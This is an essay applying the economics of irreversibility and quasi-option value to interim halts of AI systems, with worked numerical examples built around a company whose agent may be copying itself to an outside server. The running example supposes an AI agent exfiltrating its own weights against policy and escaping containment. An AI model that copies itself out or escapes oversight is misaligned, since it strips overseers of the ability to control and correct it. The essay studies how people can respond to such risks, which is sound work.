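# Irreversibility and quasi-option value as a case for interim AI halts

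## Irreversible acts, later evidence and the interim halt

A company that runs an advanced AI system, or a regulator that oversees one, will sometimes see a warning sign well before it knows what caused it. Suppose a company finds in its logs that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) is sending files to an outside server. The files may be a copy of the model, which company policy forbids it to make, or harmless test data that a badly written script sent to the wrong address. Engineers need a few weeks to find out. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether the agent stays in use, whether a release planned for next week goes ahead, and whether training of the next model continues.

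A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that an agreement, law or policy forbids outright. The term covers harm that people do with AI and harm that AI systems do autonomously, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). There is no worldwide agreement on where the lines lie. In November 2026 the head of the United Nations was still pressing governments to act, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

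The company in the example faces a suspected breach. Some evidence suggests that its agent crossed a red line, but nobody has made a finding. Such cases are likely to be common wherever red lines exist. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which brings together discussions among groups of experts, relies on incident monitoring to provide evidence for enforcement. Monitoring produces reports, which take time to check. One way to deal with this delay is an interim halt, a temporary stop to some AI activity. A company chooses the halt, or an authority orders it, before establishing the facts, and it should last only until the facts are established. OpenAI, for instance, halted some of its own training in 2026.

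A company deciding whether to halt can compare the harm it expects from carrying on with the halt cost, meaning whatever the company and everyone else lose by stopping, whether or not the suspicion proves true. In 1974 economists showed that this comparison can be incomplete when carrying on involves an irreversible act, one whose effects nobody can undo later except at a prohibitive cost, and better evidence is on its way. If the company goes ahead today, it gives up a choice that would be worth more next month, when it will know more. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from being able to act on later evidence. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment.

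### Wild land and a ring road

The idea grew out of arguments over nature conservation in the United States. In 1967 the economist John Krutilla called for public protection of places of natural beauty, arguing that markets give nobody an incentive to provide them. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) then examined the loss of whole environments, such as the clear-cutting of a redwood forest or the damming of the Grand Canyon. According to Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, Krutilla's plea was also the immediate inspiration for the paper that Anthony Fisher wrote with the economic theorist Kenneth Arrow.

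Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered a public authority that can clear a wild forest for mining or farming now, or leave it standing and decide again later. Clearing cannot be undone. The authority has a fair idea of what clearing would bring in today. It does not know what the forest will be worth in the future, but it expects to learn more. If it uses only the average future value of the forest, as many cost-benefit studies do, it overlooks the value of being able to decide later with better information, and so clears too readily.

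Such an authority might learn, for example, that a wild plant on the land is valuable. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) describes a wild relative of corn found in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico that was due for development. The plant is a perennial, unlike ordinary corn, which farmers have to sow every year. A successful hybrid might save American farmers something like $4 billion a year, a figure that Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) builds a partly hypothetical calculation around the same plant. On its assumptions, the expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion from developing the land and only about $0.8 billion from preserving it, so someone going by averages would have expected to develop eventually. Even so, the chance to learn before choosing was worth $328 million, and immediate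 development made sense only if its benefits in the present period exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

Those numbers are largely invented, and field studies are scarce. The OECD chapter describes one by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on tropical forest in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less to the decision than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

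The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The planners could build the road later, but they could not restore an old forest once it was gone. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices more often than they should. This became known as the irreversibility effect, the claim that expecting to learn more should make a decision-maker commit less to irreversible acts now. According to *Man of Merit*, an account of Henry's life (Linnemer, 2026), he spent the 1970s publishing theory in top journals while also carrying out detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

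### What the argument needs

The argument depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and learning, and it fails if any of them is missing.

Waiting for evidence is useful only if the company is uncertain about what happened. If it already knew that its agent had copied itself, it would deal with the breach, and if it knew that the files were test data, it would fix the script and carry on. The OECD chapter also allows for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, since waiting may produce better information about the probabilities themselves.

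Irreversibility matters because it lets today's decision limit tomorrow's options. In Dasgupta's example, if a cleared forest could be restored to its old state at no cost, the authority would face two separate decisions. It would clear the land today if that was worthwhile today, and restore the forest next year if it had learned by then that the forest was valuable. The prospect of learning more would give it no reason to wait. The same applies to anything an AI company can easily reverse. The company should still count the harm that the activity may do in the meantime, but the prospect of new evidence gives it no further reason to stop.

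The third requirement, learning, is the easiest to forget in practice. The OECD chapter states explicitly that delay gains nothing if ignorance will persist. A company that halts its agent and then fails to investigate will face the same decision a month later with the same information, and will have halted it for nothing. The case for an interim halt therefore depends partly on who is investigating, what they are examining, and how soon they are likely to have an answer.

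The case for a halt also depends on how the evidence arrives. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguish two situations, which can be called learning by waiting and learning by doing. In the first, evidence arrives with time even though the activity has stopped. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of forest plants while the forest stands. In the second, evidence arrives only if the activity continues or expands. An oil company that wants to know whether a field off the California coast holds commercial quantities of oil will probably have to drill some wells. Fisher and Hanemann thought the plant example was the better model for most environmental decisions, but they accepted that the case for some development gets stronger when only development can supply the information. A suspected AI breach could involve either kind of learning. Engineers can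 read old logs with the agent switched off, but they may have to let it run to learn how often it misbehaves in ordinary work.

The argument holds even if the decision-maker is neutral about risk, as the authority in Arrow and Fisher's model is, and cares only about the average result. Arrow and Fisher also wrote that an irreversible act may still be worth doing, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote against a critic. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting now, and the decision-maker then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs in the usual way. If the benefits are large enough, the right decision is to go ahead at once, even if better information will soon be available.

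### Which AI acts can be undone

It makes more sense to ask whether each act is irreversible than whether "AI" is, because the company in the example is doing several things at once, and some would be much harder to undo than others. Fisher and Krutilla sort acts by whether people can reverse the consequences and, if not, whether they can soften them. The mass loss of species is impossible to reverse and difficult to soften. Other consequences can be partly reversed. The OECD chapter points out that a forest that regrows on abandoned farmland may look just like the original but work differently as an ecosystem. These economists were all writing about nature, but their tests apply reasonably well to software.

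Publishing a model's weights comes closest to extinction in its irreversibility. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. Once they are on the public internet, people can copy them, run them on their own machines and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The company can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies. Others can still reduce the harm, for example by repairing the software that the model is good at attacking or watching for particular kinds of misuse, but these measures do not restore the option of withholding the model.

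Giving a system outside access, for example to the internet, an email account or a customer's database, is only partly reversible. The company can withdraw the access within minutes, but it cannot undo what the system did in the meantime, such as sending emails or leaking data. A copy of the model on a stranger's server may be as far out of reach as a published one. A system that can only read web pages can do less lasting damage than one that can upload files or spend money, though even a request for a web page can carry information out.

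Training a stronger successor is mostly reversible as long as the result stays secure. The company can stop the run and resume it later from a saved snapshot, or delete the finished weights. It loses the money and computing time it spent, but everyone's later choices about the model remain open. It is harder to undo the spread of knowledge or the theft of weights. People who have learned how to build the stronger system will still know how, and stolen weights would be much like published ones. If the suspect agent helped write the code or training data for its successor, a fault could also pass to the successor and be hard to find afterwards.

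Running a model inside the company, on closed systems, is the easiest of the four to undo, because staff can switch it off. The code it wrote and the decisions people made on its advice remain. Engineers can review and roll back much of this if they kept good records, though the work grows with every week of use. But internal use is only as reversible as its containment is secure. If the agent can escape on its own, running it internally already carries some of the risk of giving it outside access, even though no one decided to take that risk. The company's warning sign concerned this ability to escape, so the ranking is partly in doubt while the inquiry lasts.

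The case for a halt therefore has to be made separately for each act. It is strongest for the release planned for next week. If that release includes the weights, postponing it means a delay of a few weeks, while going ahead means the company can never again choose to withhold them, whatever the engineers report. The case is weak for running the agent in a well-sealed test environment, because the company can stop that on the day the report arrives. A case for stopping it sooner would have to rest on the harm the agent might do before then. Stopping it might be a mistake if the engineers hope to use the tests to find out what happened. A company could consistently postpone the release, cut off outside access and keep the agent running under supervision.

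Regulators would need separate controls to do the same. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings among AI scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), partly addresses this need. It recommends that governments require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and that registration give them the means to curb both the distribution and the operation of dangerous models. Distribution and operation are near opposite ends of the ranking, so a government that could control each separately could stop one and allow the other.

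A fair objection to classifying each act separately is that acts that look reversible one by one can be irreversible together, if each makes the next harder to refuse. A company that has spent a fortune training a successor model will be under pressure to release it. Where that pressure is strong, the training run shares some of the release's irreversibility. How much depends on the company and its rivals, and one would want evidence of it before treating every training run as equivalent to a release.

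Even for the release of weights, the argument establishes only that waiting has some value. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the net benefit of waiting can be negative even though quasi-option value never is. It is therefore still unclear whether the argument supports a halt in a real suspected breach, given the losses a halt would cause and how slow and patchy the evidence tends to be.

The decision is harder if the halt itself has irreversible effects. The OECD chapter describes this problem with global warming. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, so some people want to wait until the science improves, but the warming that continues in the meantime may also be irreversible. Similarly, a careful AI company that halts for three months may permanently lose its lead to a less careful one, and a patient may die without a diagnosis that the halted system would have made. In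 such cases, both halting and continuing close off options, so the company can't choose between them on the principle of keeping its options open.

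## The two-period proof that keeping a choice open has extra value

The 1974 proof covers a simpler situation, in which only one of the two choices closes anything off. Arrow and Fisher wrote it in one notation and Henry in another. Most later work follows a cleaner version by the economist Michael Hanemann, which Fisher and Hanemann used in 1989. His version requires only taking averages and picking the larger of two numbers.

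### The model

The model has two periods, now and later, and one act that nobody can undo. In Hanemann's notation, the first-period decision d₁ equals 1 if the decision-maker commits the act and 0 if they hold back. They know the first-period benefit of either choice, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefit also depends on something unknown, θ, which might be the medicinal value of a forest's plants or the true cause of a warning sign. This benefit is B₂(1, θ) if the act has been done and B₂(0, θ) if it has not. A decision-maker who held back at first can still choose either of these later, but one who acted can only get B₂(1, θ).

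Suppose the decision-maker holds back and expects to learn θ before choosing again. Holding back is then worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

where E[ ] means the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and max picks the larger of the two amounts in the braces. Now suppose instead that the decision-maker ignores the prospect of learning, replaces the unknown benefits with their averages, and plans the later choice on that basis. They would put the value of holding back at

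V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The formulas differ only in the order of two steps, averaging over the possible cases and choosing the better option. With learning, the decision-maker finds out the facts and then picks the better option in each case, so the formula averages the values of those choices. Without learning, the formula averages each option's value first, because a single choice has to serve for every case.

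Acting at once is worth the same either way, because it leaves nothing to choose later:

V̂(1) = V∗(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Fisher and Hanemann let their planner develop any fraction of the land, but they assume benefits rise linearly with the area developed, so the best choice is always all or nothing. They also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on whether development has begun. Without these assumptions, the prospect of learning can favour less caution.

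### The proof

For every θ, the larger of the two second-period benefits is at least as big as each of them, so its average is at least as big as each of their averages. E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] is therefore at least as big as the larger of E[B₂(0, θ)] and E[B₂(1, θ)], so V̂(0) can't be less than V∗(0). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reaches this result in one line by citing Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of which this is a special case.

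Quasi-option value is the gap between the two:

QOV = V̂(0) − V∗(0)

Because acting at once has the same value with or without learning, subtracting it from both sides gives

V̂(0) − V̂(1) = [V∗(0) − V∗(1)] + QOV

The left side is the true advantage of holding back. The bracket on the right is the advantage a planner would calculate from averages. The difference between them is quasi-option value, which is never negative, so a planner who uses averages either gets the advantage of holding back right or understates it. Using averages can therefore lead the planner to take an irreversible action that should have been postponed, but never to hold back when acting would be better. This is the irreversibility effect for an all-or-nothing choice, and the proof does not assume risk aversion.

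Quasi-option value can be zero, however. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a survey also titled *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that the news must be able to favor either choice. If every report the planner might receive would lead to the same choice, the reports have no value for the decision.

Arrow and Fisher's original argument shows more concretely what the number measures. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, reconstructs it with only two possible futures. In one, the standing forest turns out to be worth less than the cleared land, and in the other, more. Suppose the cleared land is worth more on average. A planner who ignores learning will clear the forest now if clearing yields any more than preservation in the present period. A planner who expects to learn should demand a bigger present gain. The extra amount is the probability that the forest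 turns out to be worth more, multiplied by how much more, and discounted because the loss lies in the future. It is the average loss from being stuck with a decision one would like to reverse.

Henry's version compares the same two ways of deciding. Graham-Tomasi describes Henry's irreversibility effect as the amount by which the expected net benefits of development fall when the planner allows for uncertainty and learning instead of treating the future as certain.

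### The suspected breach in numbers

The company from the earlier example, whose agent is sending files to an outside server, can make the same calculation. The figures are invented and could be in millions of dollars. The chance that the breach is real is 0.1. Carrying on loses 80 if the breach is real and gains 10 if it is not. Stopping for good yields 0. A halt costs 2 whether or not the breach is real. During the halt, engineers run an investigation that catches 80% of real breaches but wrongly flags 10% of innocent cases.

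Truth and report can combine in four ways. The last column gives the probability of each combination times the gain or loss from carrying on.

| Truth and report | Probability | Contribution if the company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Real breach, flagged | 0.08 | −6.4 |
| Real breach, missed | 0.02 | −1.6 |
| Innocent, wrongly flagged | 0.09 | +0.9 |
| Innocent, cleared | 0.81 | +8.1 |

A company that carries on regardless gets the total of all four rows, which is 1. That beats stopping for good, so a company that went by averages would carry on.

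A company that halts can wait for the report, then resume if the report clears the agent and stop for good if it raises a flag. The company receives only the payoffs from the two rows without a flag, which total 8.1 − 1.6 = 6.5. Subtracting 2 for the halt makes halting worth 4.5. Stopping after a flag is right even though more than half of flags are false alarms, because a flag raises the probability of a real breach from 10% to about 47%, and continuing would then lose about 32 on average.

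To find the quasi-option value, one has to ask what the halt would be worth if the company learned nothing from it. The company would pay 2, know no more than before, and then carry on for an expected 1, so the halt would be worth −1. In the notation of the model, V̂(0) is 4.5 and V∗(0) is −1, and quasi-option value is 5.5. The table gives the same answer. By acting on the report, the company avoids an average loss of 6.4 from real breaches and gives up an average gain of 0.9 from innocent cases, which leaves 5.5. (The engineers do not learn θ for certain here, as the planner in the model does. The proof still works, because one can average the benefits separately for each possible report and then make the same comparison.)

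With perfect evidence, the company would stop if the breach was real and resume otherwise. Halting would be worth 9 − 2 = 7, and quasi-option value would be 8, the probability of a real breach multiplied by the loss (0.1 × 80), as Arrow and Fisher's argument implies. Imperfect evidence reduces quasi-option value by 2.5, with 1.6 lost through missed breaches and 0.9 through false alarms.

A halt also guards against shutting the agent down unnecessarily. If the probability of a real breach were 0.12 instead of 0.1, carrying on would be worth −0.8, so a company going by averages would shut the agent down for good. A halt would still be worth 4, because in most cases the report would let the company resume.

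### The value of information and real option value

Two other quantities sound like quasi-option value but often differ from it. One is the value of information, which is how much better off the decision-maker is overall for being able to learn. Without an investigation, the company's best choice is to carry on, which is worth 1. If it can use the report only by halting, its best choice with an investigation is to halt, which is worth 4.5. The value of information is therefore 3.5, while quasi-option value is 5.5.

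Fisher and Hanemann suggest that one could measure quasi-option value by asking planners what they would pay for information about future benefits, assuming they have not already closed off the choice by developing. A company that has already halted would pay up to 5.5 for the engineers' report, because without the report the halt loses 2. A company that has not yet decided would pay up to 3.5, because it could still avoid that loss by carrying on.

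Quasi-option value is therefore the value of information conditional on the decision-maker having held back. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that it differs from the value of information in the whole decision but is never smaller. If holding back would be the best choice even without learning, the two are equal. If acting at once is best even with learning, the information has no value to the overall decision, but quasi-option value can still be positive. In the remaining case, which is the company's, learning changes the decision from acting to holding back, and quasi-option value is the larger of the two.

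*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) disputes the lower bound. Its counterexample is a project that would lose money if started today but should make money, on average, if started later. The disagreement arises because the paper measures the gain from learning against an investor who must act now or never, while Fisher and Hanemann measure it against a planner who ignores learning but may still act later. The bound always holds under Fisher and Hanemann's benchmark.

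The now-or-never benchmark comes from the economics of business investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible but can be delayed to get better information about prices and costs. Real option value is the full value of being able to postpone an investment, including gains that do not depend on learning. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the idea widely known in a 1994 book. The OECD chapter warns that finance writers often call real option value simply "option value". Environmental economics also has an older, different "option value", which depends on aversion to risk and, as Fisher notes, can be negative.

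Dixit and Pindyck's standard example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for ever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. The 2015 paper uses this example to calculate both real option value and quasi-option value. Building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so real option value, the gain over building now, is 173. An investor who waited a year but learned nothing would still build, and that plan is worth 545. Quasi-option value, the gain from learning the price while waiting, is therefore about 227. It exceeds real option value by about 55, which is what the investor loses by delaying a profitable factory.

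Fisher argued in 1997 that real option value and quasi-option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof and split real option value into quasi-option value and a separate value of postponement. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, concluded that both sides had overlooked a case. The two values can coincide if the investor would wait even without a prospect of learning. If acting at once looks best without learning, the value of postponement is negative and real option value is smaller than quasi-option value. The company's choice is of this second kind, so its real option value is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5.

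That is also its value of information. According to Fujii and Ishikawa, in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, the two values are equal in the standard model but not when several decision-makers affect one another's results. A company with close rivals therefore can't assume that they match.

Real option value is more convenient than quasi-option value for deciding whether to wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, proves that postponing is strictly better than acting now whenever real option value is positive. A positive quasi-option value does not guarantee this. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and then returns either 4 or nothing with equal probability, and the investor can delay it by one period. If delay reduces all later costs and returns by 10%, quasi-option value is 0.45, real option value is 0.35,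 and the investor should wait. If delay reduces them by 40%, quasi-option value is still 0.3, but real option value is zero and the investor should go ahead. The same would happen to the company if its halt cost were 7 instead of 2. Quasi-option value would still be 5.5, but halting would be worth 1.5 less than carrying on.

Quasi-option value is useful because it isolates what the evidence contributes. This matters for a proposed halt because someone has to do the investigating and someone has to pay for it. Fisher and Hanemann noted in 1985 that information is not worth buying if it costs more than its expected value. The example treats the engineers' work as free, but if it cost more than 3.5, carrying on would be better than halting.

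### Counting the same value twice

A properly structured calculation of what a halt is worth already includes quasi-option value, so adding it on top counts the same benefit twice. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman wrote that quasi-option value is a product of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it. Fisher and Hanemann disputed Freeman's conclusions but agreed with him on this point.

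Such an analysis usually uses a decision tree, a diagram that sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur. The analyst works backwards from the final results, picking the best option at each choice and averaging at each chance event. The figure of 4.5 for the halt was calculated this way and already accounts for the company reading the report and acting on it. Adding 5.5 would raise the halt's value to 10, which is impossible, because even if the company learned the whole truth for free on the first day, it could expect only 9, from a gain of 10 in the nine cases out of ten that are innocent.

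Quasi-option value is a correction for calculations that leave out learning. If an analyst has used averages and valued the halt at −1, adding 5.5 gives the correct value of 4.5. The analyst can instead subtract 5.5 from the value of carrying on, as a tax on the irreversible act. Carrying on is then worth −4.5 and the halt −1, so the halt is still better by 3.5. Arrow and Fisher's number works as such a tax, and Graham-Tomasi proposes calling it a quasi-option tax to distinguish it from measures of the value of information. In the all-or-nothing case, the tax equals the conditional value of information, which here is the 5.5 that the report is worth to a company that has already halted. The two can differ when the planner can choose how much to develop.

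The same mistake could easily occur in AI policy. Suppose a regulator requires a company to submit a full decision tree for a suspected breach, including what the investigation might find and how the company would respond. If the regulator then demands an extra margin of safety because the act is irreversible and more evidence is coming, it counts those factors twice. The regulator may have other grounds for a margin, such as aversion to very large losses or doubts about the company's figures, but it would have to argue for them separately.

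### Continuing while investigating

A company could also keep the agent running while its engineers investigate, and stop it if they flag a breach. This is a stronger alternative to a halt than the one considered so far, in which the company carries on whatever its engineers find, as few companies would. The company saves the halt cost and still gets the report, but it risks the harm happening before the report arrives.

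Let h be the chance, if the breach is real, that the harm lands before the evidence does. The company again resumes or continues in the cleared cases and loses 1.6 on average through the breaches that the investigation misses, which leaves the same 6.5 as before. It pays no halt cost. But in a fraction h of the real breaches that the engineers do catch, they catch them too late, and the company loses the 80 anyway. On average this costs it 0.08 × 80 × h, or 6.4h. Continuing while investigating is therefore worth

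6.5 − 6.4h

A halt is worth 4.5, and continuing is worth 6.5 − 6.4h. If h is zero, continuing is better by 2, the full halt cost. If h is 0.5, continuing is worth 3.3, so the halt is better. The two are equal when 6.4h = 2, so the halt is better only if h exceeds about 0.31.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the probability that the breach is real, s the share of real breaches that the investigation detects, f the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, G the gain from carrying on if the case is innocent, L the loss if it is not, and c the halt cost. The two policies are worth

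Halt: (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − s)L − c

Continue while investigating: (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − s)L − p × s × L × h

The first two terms are the same in both lines, so the halt is better when

p × s × L × h > c

The product of the breach probability, the detection rate, the loss and the chance that harm comes first must exceed the halt cost. The gain from the agent and the false-alarm rate do not appear in this condition because both policies respond to the report in the same way. They still affect whether the company should act on the report at all. A halt must also be better than both continuing regardless of the report and stopping permanently, as it is in the example.

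The condition implies that a poor investigation weakens the case for a halt, even though it leaves more uncertain. If the engineers caught only 50% of real breaches, h would have to exceed 0.5 before halting was worthwhile. This is because a temporary halt protects the company only against breaches that the investigation eventually finds. If the investigation misses a breach, the company resumes and the harm follows.

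This result fits the economists' framework, but it needs a more general version than the one for clearing forests. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider an authority that decides in each period whether to control pollution in a lake. Here the irreversible damage comes from failing to intervene. If the authority controls the pollution and later learns that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it waits too long, a less desirable species may replace the lake trout, and the trout may not return even when the water is clean. A company with a suspect agent already in use is in much the same position. Because the damage may not come at once, the authority can learn something useful even while it does nothing.

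Fisher and Hanemann therefore define option value in this setting as the difference between two conditional values of information, one for intervening now and one for not intervening. For the company, the evidence is worth 5.5 if it halts. If the company continues, the evidence raises the value of its position from 1 to 6.5 − 6.4h, a gain of 5.5 − 6.4h. The difference is 6.4h, the left side of the general condition. The company receives the report under both policies, so this difference counts only the cases in which the report would come too late if the company continued.

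The two-period model is the extreme case, in which acting now makes all later evidence useless. The company reaches that extreme before h gets to 1, at about 0.86. Above that, most of the harm that a flag could have prevented has already happened, so a company that kept its agent running would do better to ignore the flags than to act on them and lose the innocent cases they include. Continuing is then worth 1, the same as when the company carries on regardless, and the advantage of a halt returns to 3.5.

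The size of h depends largely on the act. It is close to 1 for a release of model weights, because the harm becomes unavoidable once strangers copy the files, even if it takes months to appear. For an agent in a well-sealed test environment, h is close to zero, so the condition favours letting it run. An agent with internet access is the hard case because its h lies somewhere in between.

The length of the investigation also matters. If a real breach had a 10% chance of doing its harm in each week that the agent ran, h would be about 0.27 for a three-week investigation and 0.34 for a four-week one. With a halt cost of 2, the company should keep the agent running during the three-week investigation but halt it during the four-week one. In practice, a longer halt would usually cost more, which weakens the case for halting.

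The condition treats the halt cost as a single loss that ends with the halt, so a halt that does lasting damage requires a different calculation. It also assumes that the engineers learn as much with the agent switched off as with it running. The company will rarely know h precisely. An estimate of 0.2 favours continuing and one of 0.4 favours halting, but engineers would probably struggle to tell those apart in the first days after a warning sign. At 0.2, a needless halt would leave the company 0.72 worse off than continuing, and at 0.4, a failure to halt would leave it 0.56 worse off, so neither mistake would be a disaster on these figures. The loss from wrongly continuing grows much larger if h turns out to be near 1.

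A company can also try to reduce h without halting. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity", which need not mean stopping it. Suppose h is 0.4, so continuing is worth 3.94 and halting is worth 4.5. If the company could lower h to 0.1 by cutting off the agent's outside access, at a cost of 0.5, continuing under that restriction would be worth 5.36, more than halting or continuing unrestricted.

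## When expecting to learn does not favour caution

The two-period proof assumes that the choice is in effect all-or-nothing and that the evidence arrives whatever the decision-maker does. Real decisions often violate one of these assumptions. If the decision-maker can choose how much of a risky activity to allow, expecting to learn can justify allowing more of it now. A halt can also prevent the learning that was supposed to justify it, if the evidence comes from the activity itself.

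### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who face the same risk but expect to learn different amounts about it. Each chooses an amount x₁ now, then sees a signal, revises their beliefs and chooses a second amount x₂ from whatever range x₁ has left open. Let zᵢ be the possible facts, and let ξ be the list of probabilities ξᵢ that the decision-maker gives them after the signal. The best result they can then expect is

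J(x₁, ξ) = max Σ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ)

where U is the total payoff and the maximum runs over every x₂ still available. The condition concerns the slope ∂J/∂x₁, which measures how much a little more x₁ today adds to or takes from later prospects. If the slope is concave in ξ, better information makes the best x₁ smaller or leaves it alone. If the slope is convex in ξ, better information makes the best x₁ larger or leaves it alone. If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signal.

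Better information spreads beliefs out. Someone who would have stayed at 50% now expects to end up at, say, 90% or 10%, though the average is still 50%. Spreading out a function's inputs lowers its average output if the function is concave and raises it if the function is convex. So if the slope is concave in beliefs, a person who expects to learn more expects a lower average return from extra x₁ and chooses less of it.

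For an all-or-nothing irreversible act, Epstein shows that the prospect of learning always counts against acting, whatever the payoffs look like, and calls the result trivial. His more interesting success is a planner who can pave any share of some farmland for highways, now or later, but cannot turn highway back into farmland. Suppose that keeping one more acre will prove worth 4 more than paving it if farmland turns out to be valuable, and 2 less if it does not, with equal probability. A planner who will learn nothing expects to gain 1 by keeping the acre. A planner who will learn the truth can still pave it after bad news, so keeping it is worth half of 4, which is 2. That planner paves less today. (Here x₁ is the land left intact, so it is a convex slope that favours caution.)

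The effect can fail when a person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Money spent is gone, so spending is the irreversible act. Suppose the person starts with 100, first-period savings earn nothing, and whatever they carry into the last period will be multiplied by either 4 or ¼, with equal probability. They may or may not find out which before the second decision. The answer depends on α, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. With no discounting of the future, Epstein's formula gives these first-period savings:

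| α | Savings if nothing will be learned | Savings if the return will be known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | No effect | No effect |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

The person with an α of 2 spends more now when they expect to learn. Information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save, but it also makes the future look better on average, which is a reason to worry less about it and spend. In this problem, the second reason outweighs the first whenever α is above 1. The changes are small here, but the irreversibility effect was supposed to determine their direction.

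### A slowdown in numbers

The same reversal can happen to a company that just adds up its gains and losses in money. Suppose a different company from the one in the earlier example must decide how many thousand tasks its agent may run in each of two months. Running x thousand tasks in a month earns 10x − x²/2. The agent is as likely to be harmful as harmless. If it is harmful, the loss is the square of the total number of tasks (in thousands) over both months, because leaked data does more damage the more of it there is.

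If the company will learn nothing, it should run 3.3 thousand tasks each month. If it will learn the truth after one month, it should run 5 thousand in the first month, then 10 thousand if the agent is harmless and none if it is harmful. Expecting to learn raises the risky activity in the first month by half, but lowers the total in the harmful case from 6.7 thousand tasks to 5 thousand. The company can run more tasks early on because it will be able to stop after the first month if the agent is harmful.

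Irreversibility still matters in this example, but other considerations outweigh it. Suppose the loss in the harmful case were twice as large. After bad news, the company would want to take back some of the tasks it had already run, but couldn't. It should run 3.3 thousand tasks in the first month. If it could take tasks back by giving up roughly what they earned, it should run 4.3 thousand, so irreversibility does make it more careful. But 3.3 thousand is still more than the 2 thousand it should run with no prospect of learning.

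Paving the farmland only limits what the planner can do later, whereas running the company's tasks also adds directly to the later loss. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, point out that most environmental problems accumulate in this second way. For instance, society is unlikely to want to emit a negative amount of greenhouse gases in future, and it is more likely that high emissions now will force severe cuts later.

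### How widely the effect survives

This mattered most in practice for climate policy, where many economists had argued that the prospect of better science was a reason to cut emissions sooner. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so those conditions cannot determine whether the irreversibility effect applies. They derived a different condition under which it does. Times Higher Education reported their more provocative claim that increasing emissions might even be beneficial.

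Gollier and colleagues then looked for a general rule, using a model in which people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic and the damage depends on their total consumption. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, where v is the utility of consumption, and prudence is P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. The prospect of better information reduces early consumption only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion (P ≥ 2A). If relative risk aversion is constant, it must be no greater than 1 to meet this condition, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings problem. Published estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100, as Gollier and colleagues note, so the evidence hardly settles whether people meet the condition.

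In their simulations, the effect of better evidence depended heavily on the risk parameter. The quality of the evidence was raised from useless to good enough to move a 50% belief to 70% or 30%. With a parameter of 0.5, this lowered the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reduce the stock of toxic product later. With a parameter of 2, better evidence raised early consumption when people could reduce the stock later, and had no consistent effect when they could not.

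Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), two of whom helped develop quasi-option value, argued in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the effect holds much more widely than this literature suggests. Conditions that others had called necessary are only sufficient, they argued, so the effect may still hold when one of them fails. They also redefined the effect as a move towards the most flexible choice, which is not always the smallest one. For example, a firm that cannot easily replace machines with workers may keep more options open by buying more machines. This definition is reasonable, but it preserves the effect partly by dropping the claim that learning favours doing less.

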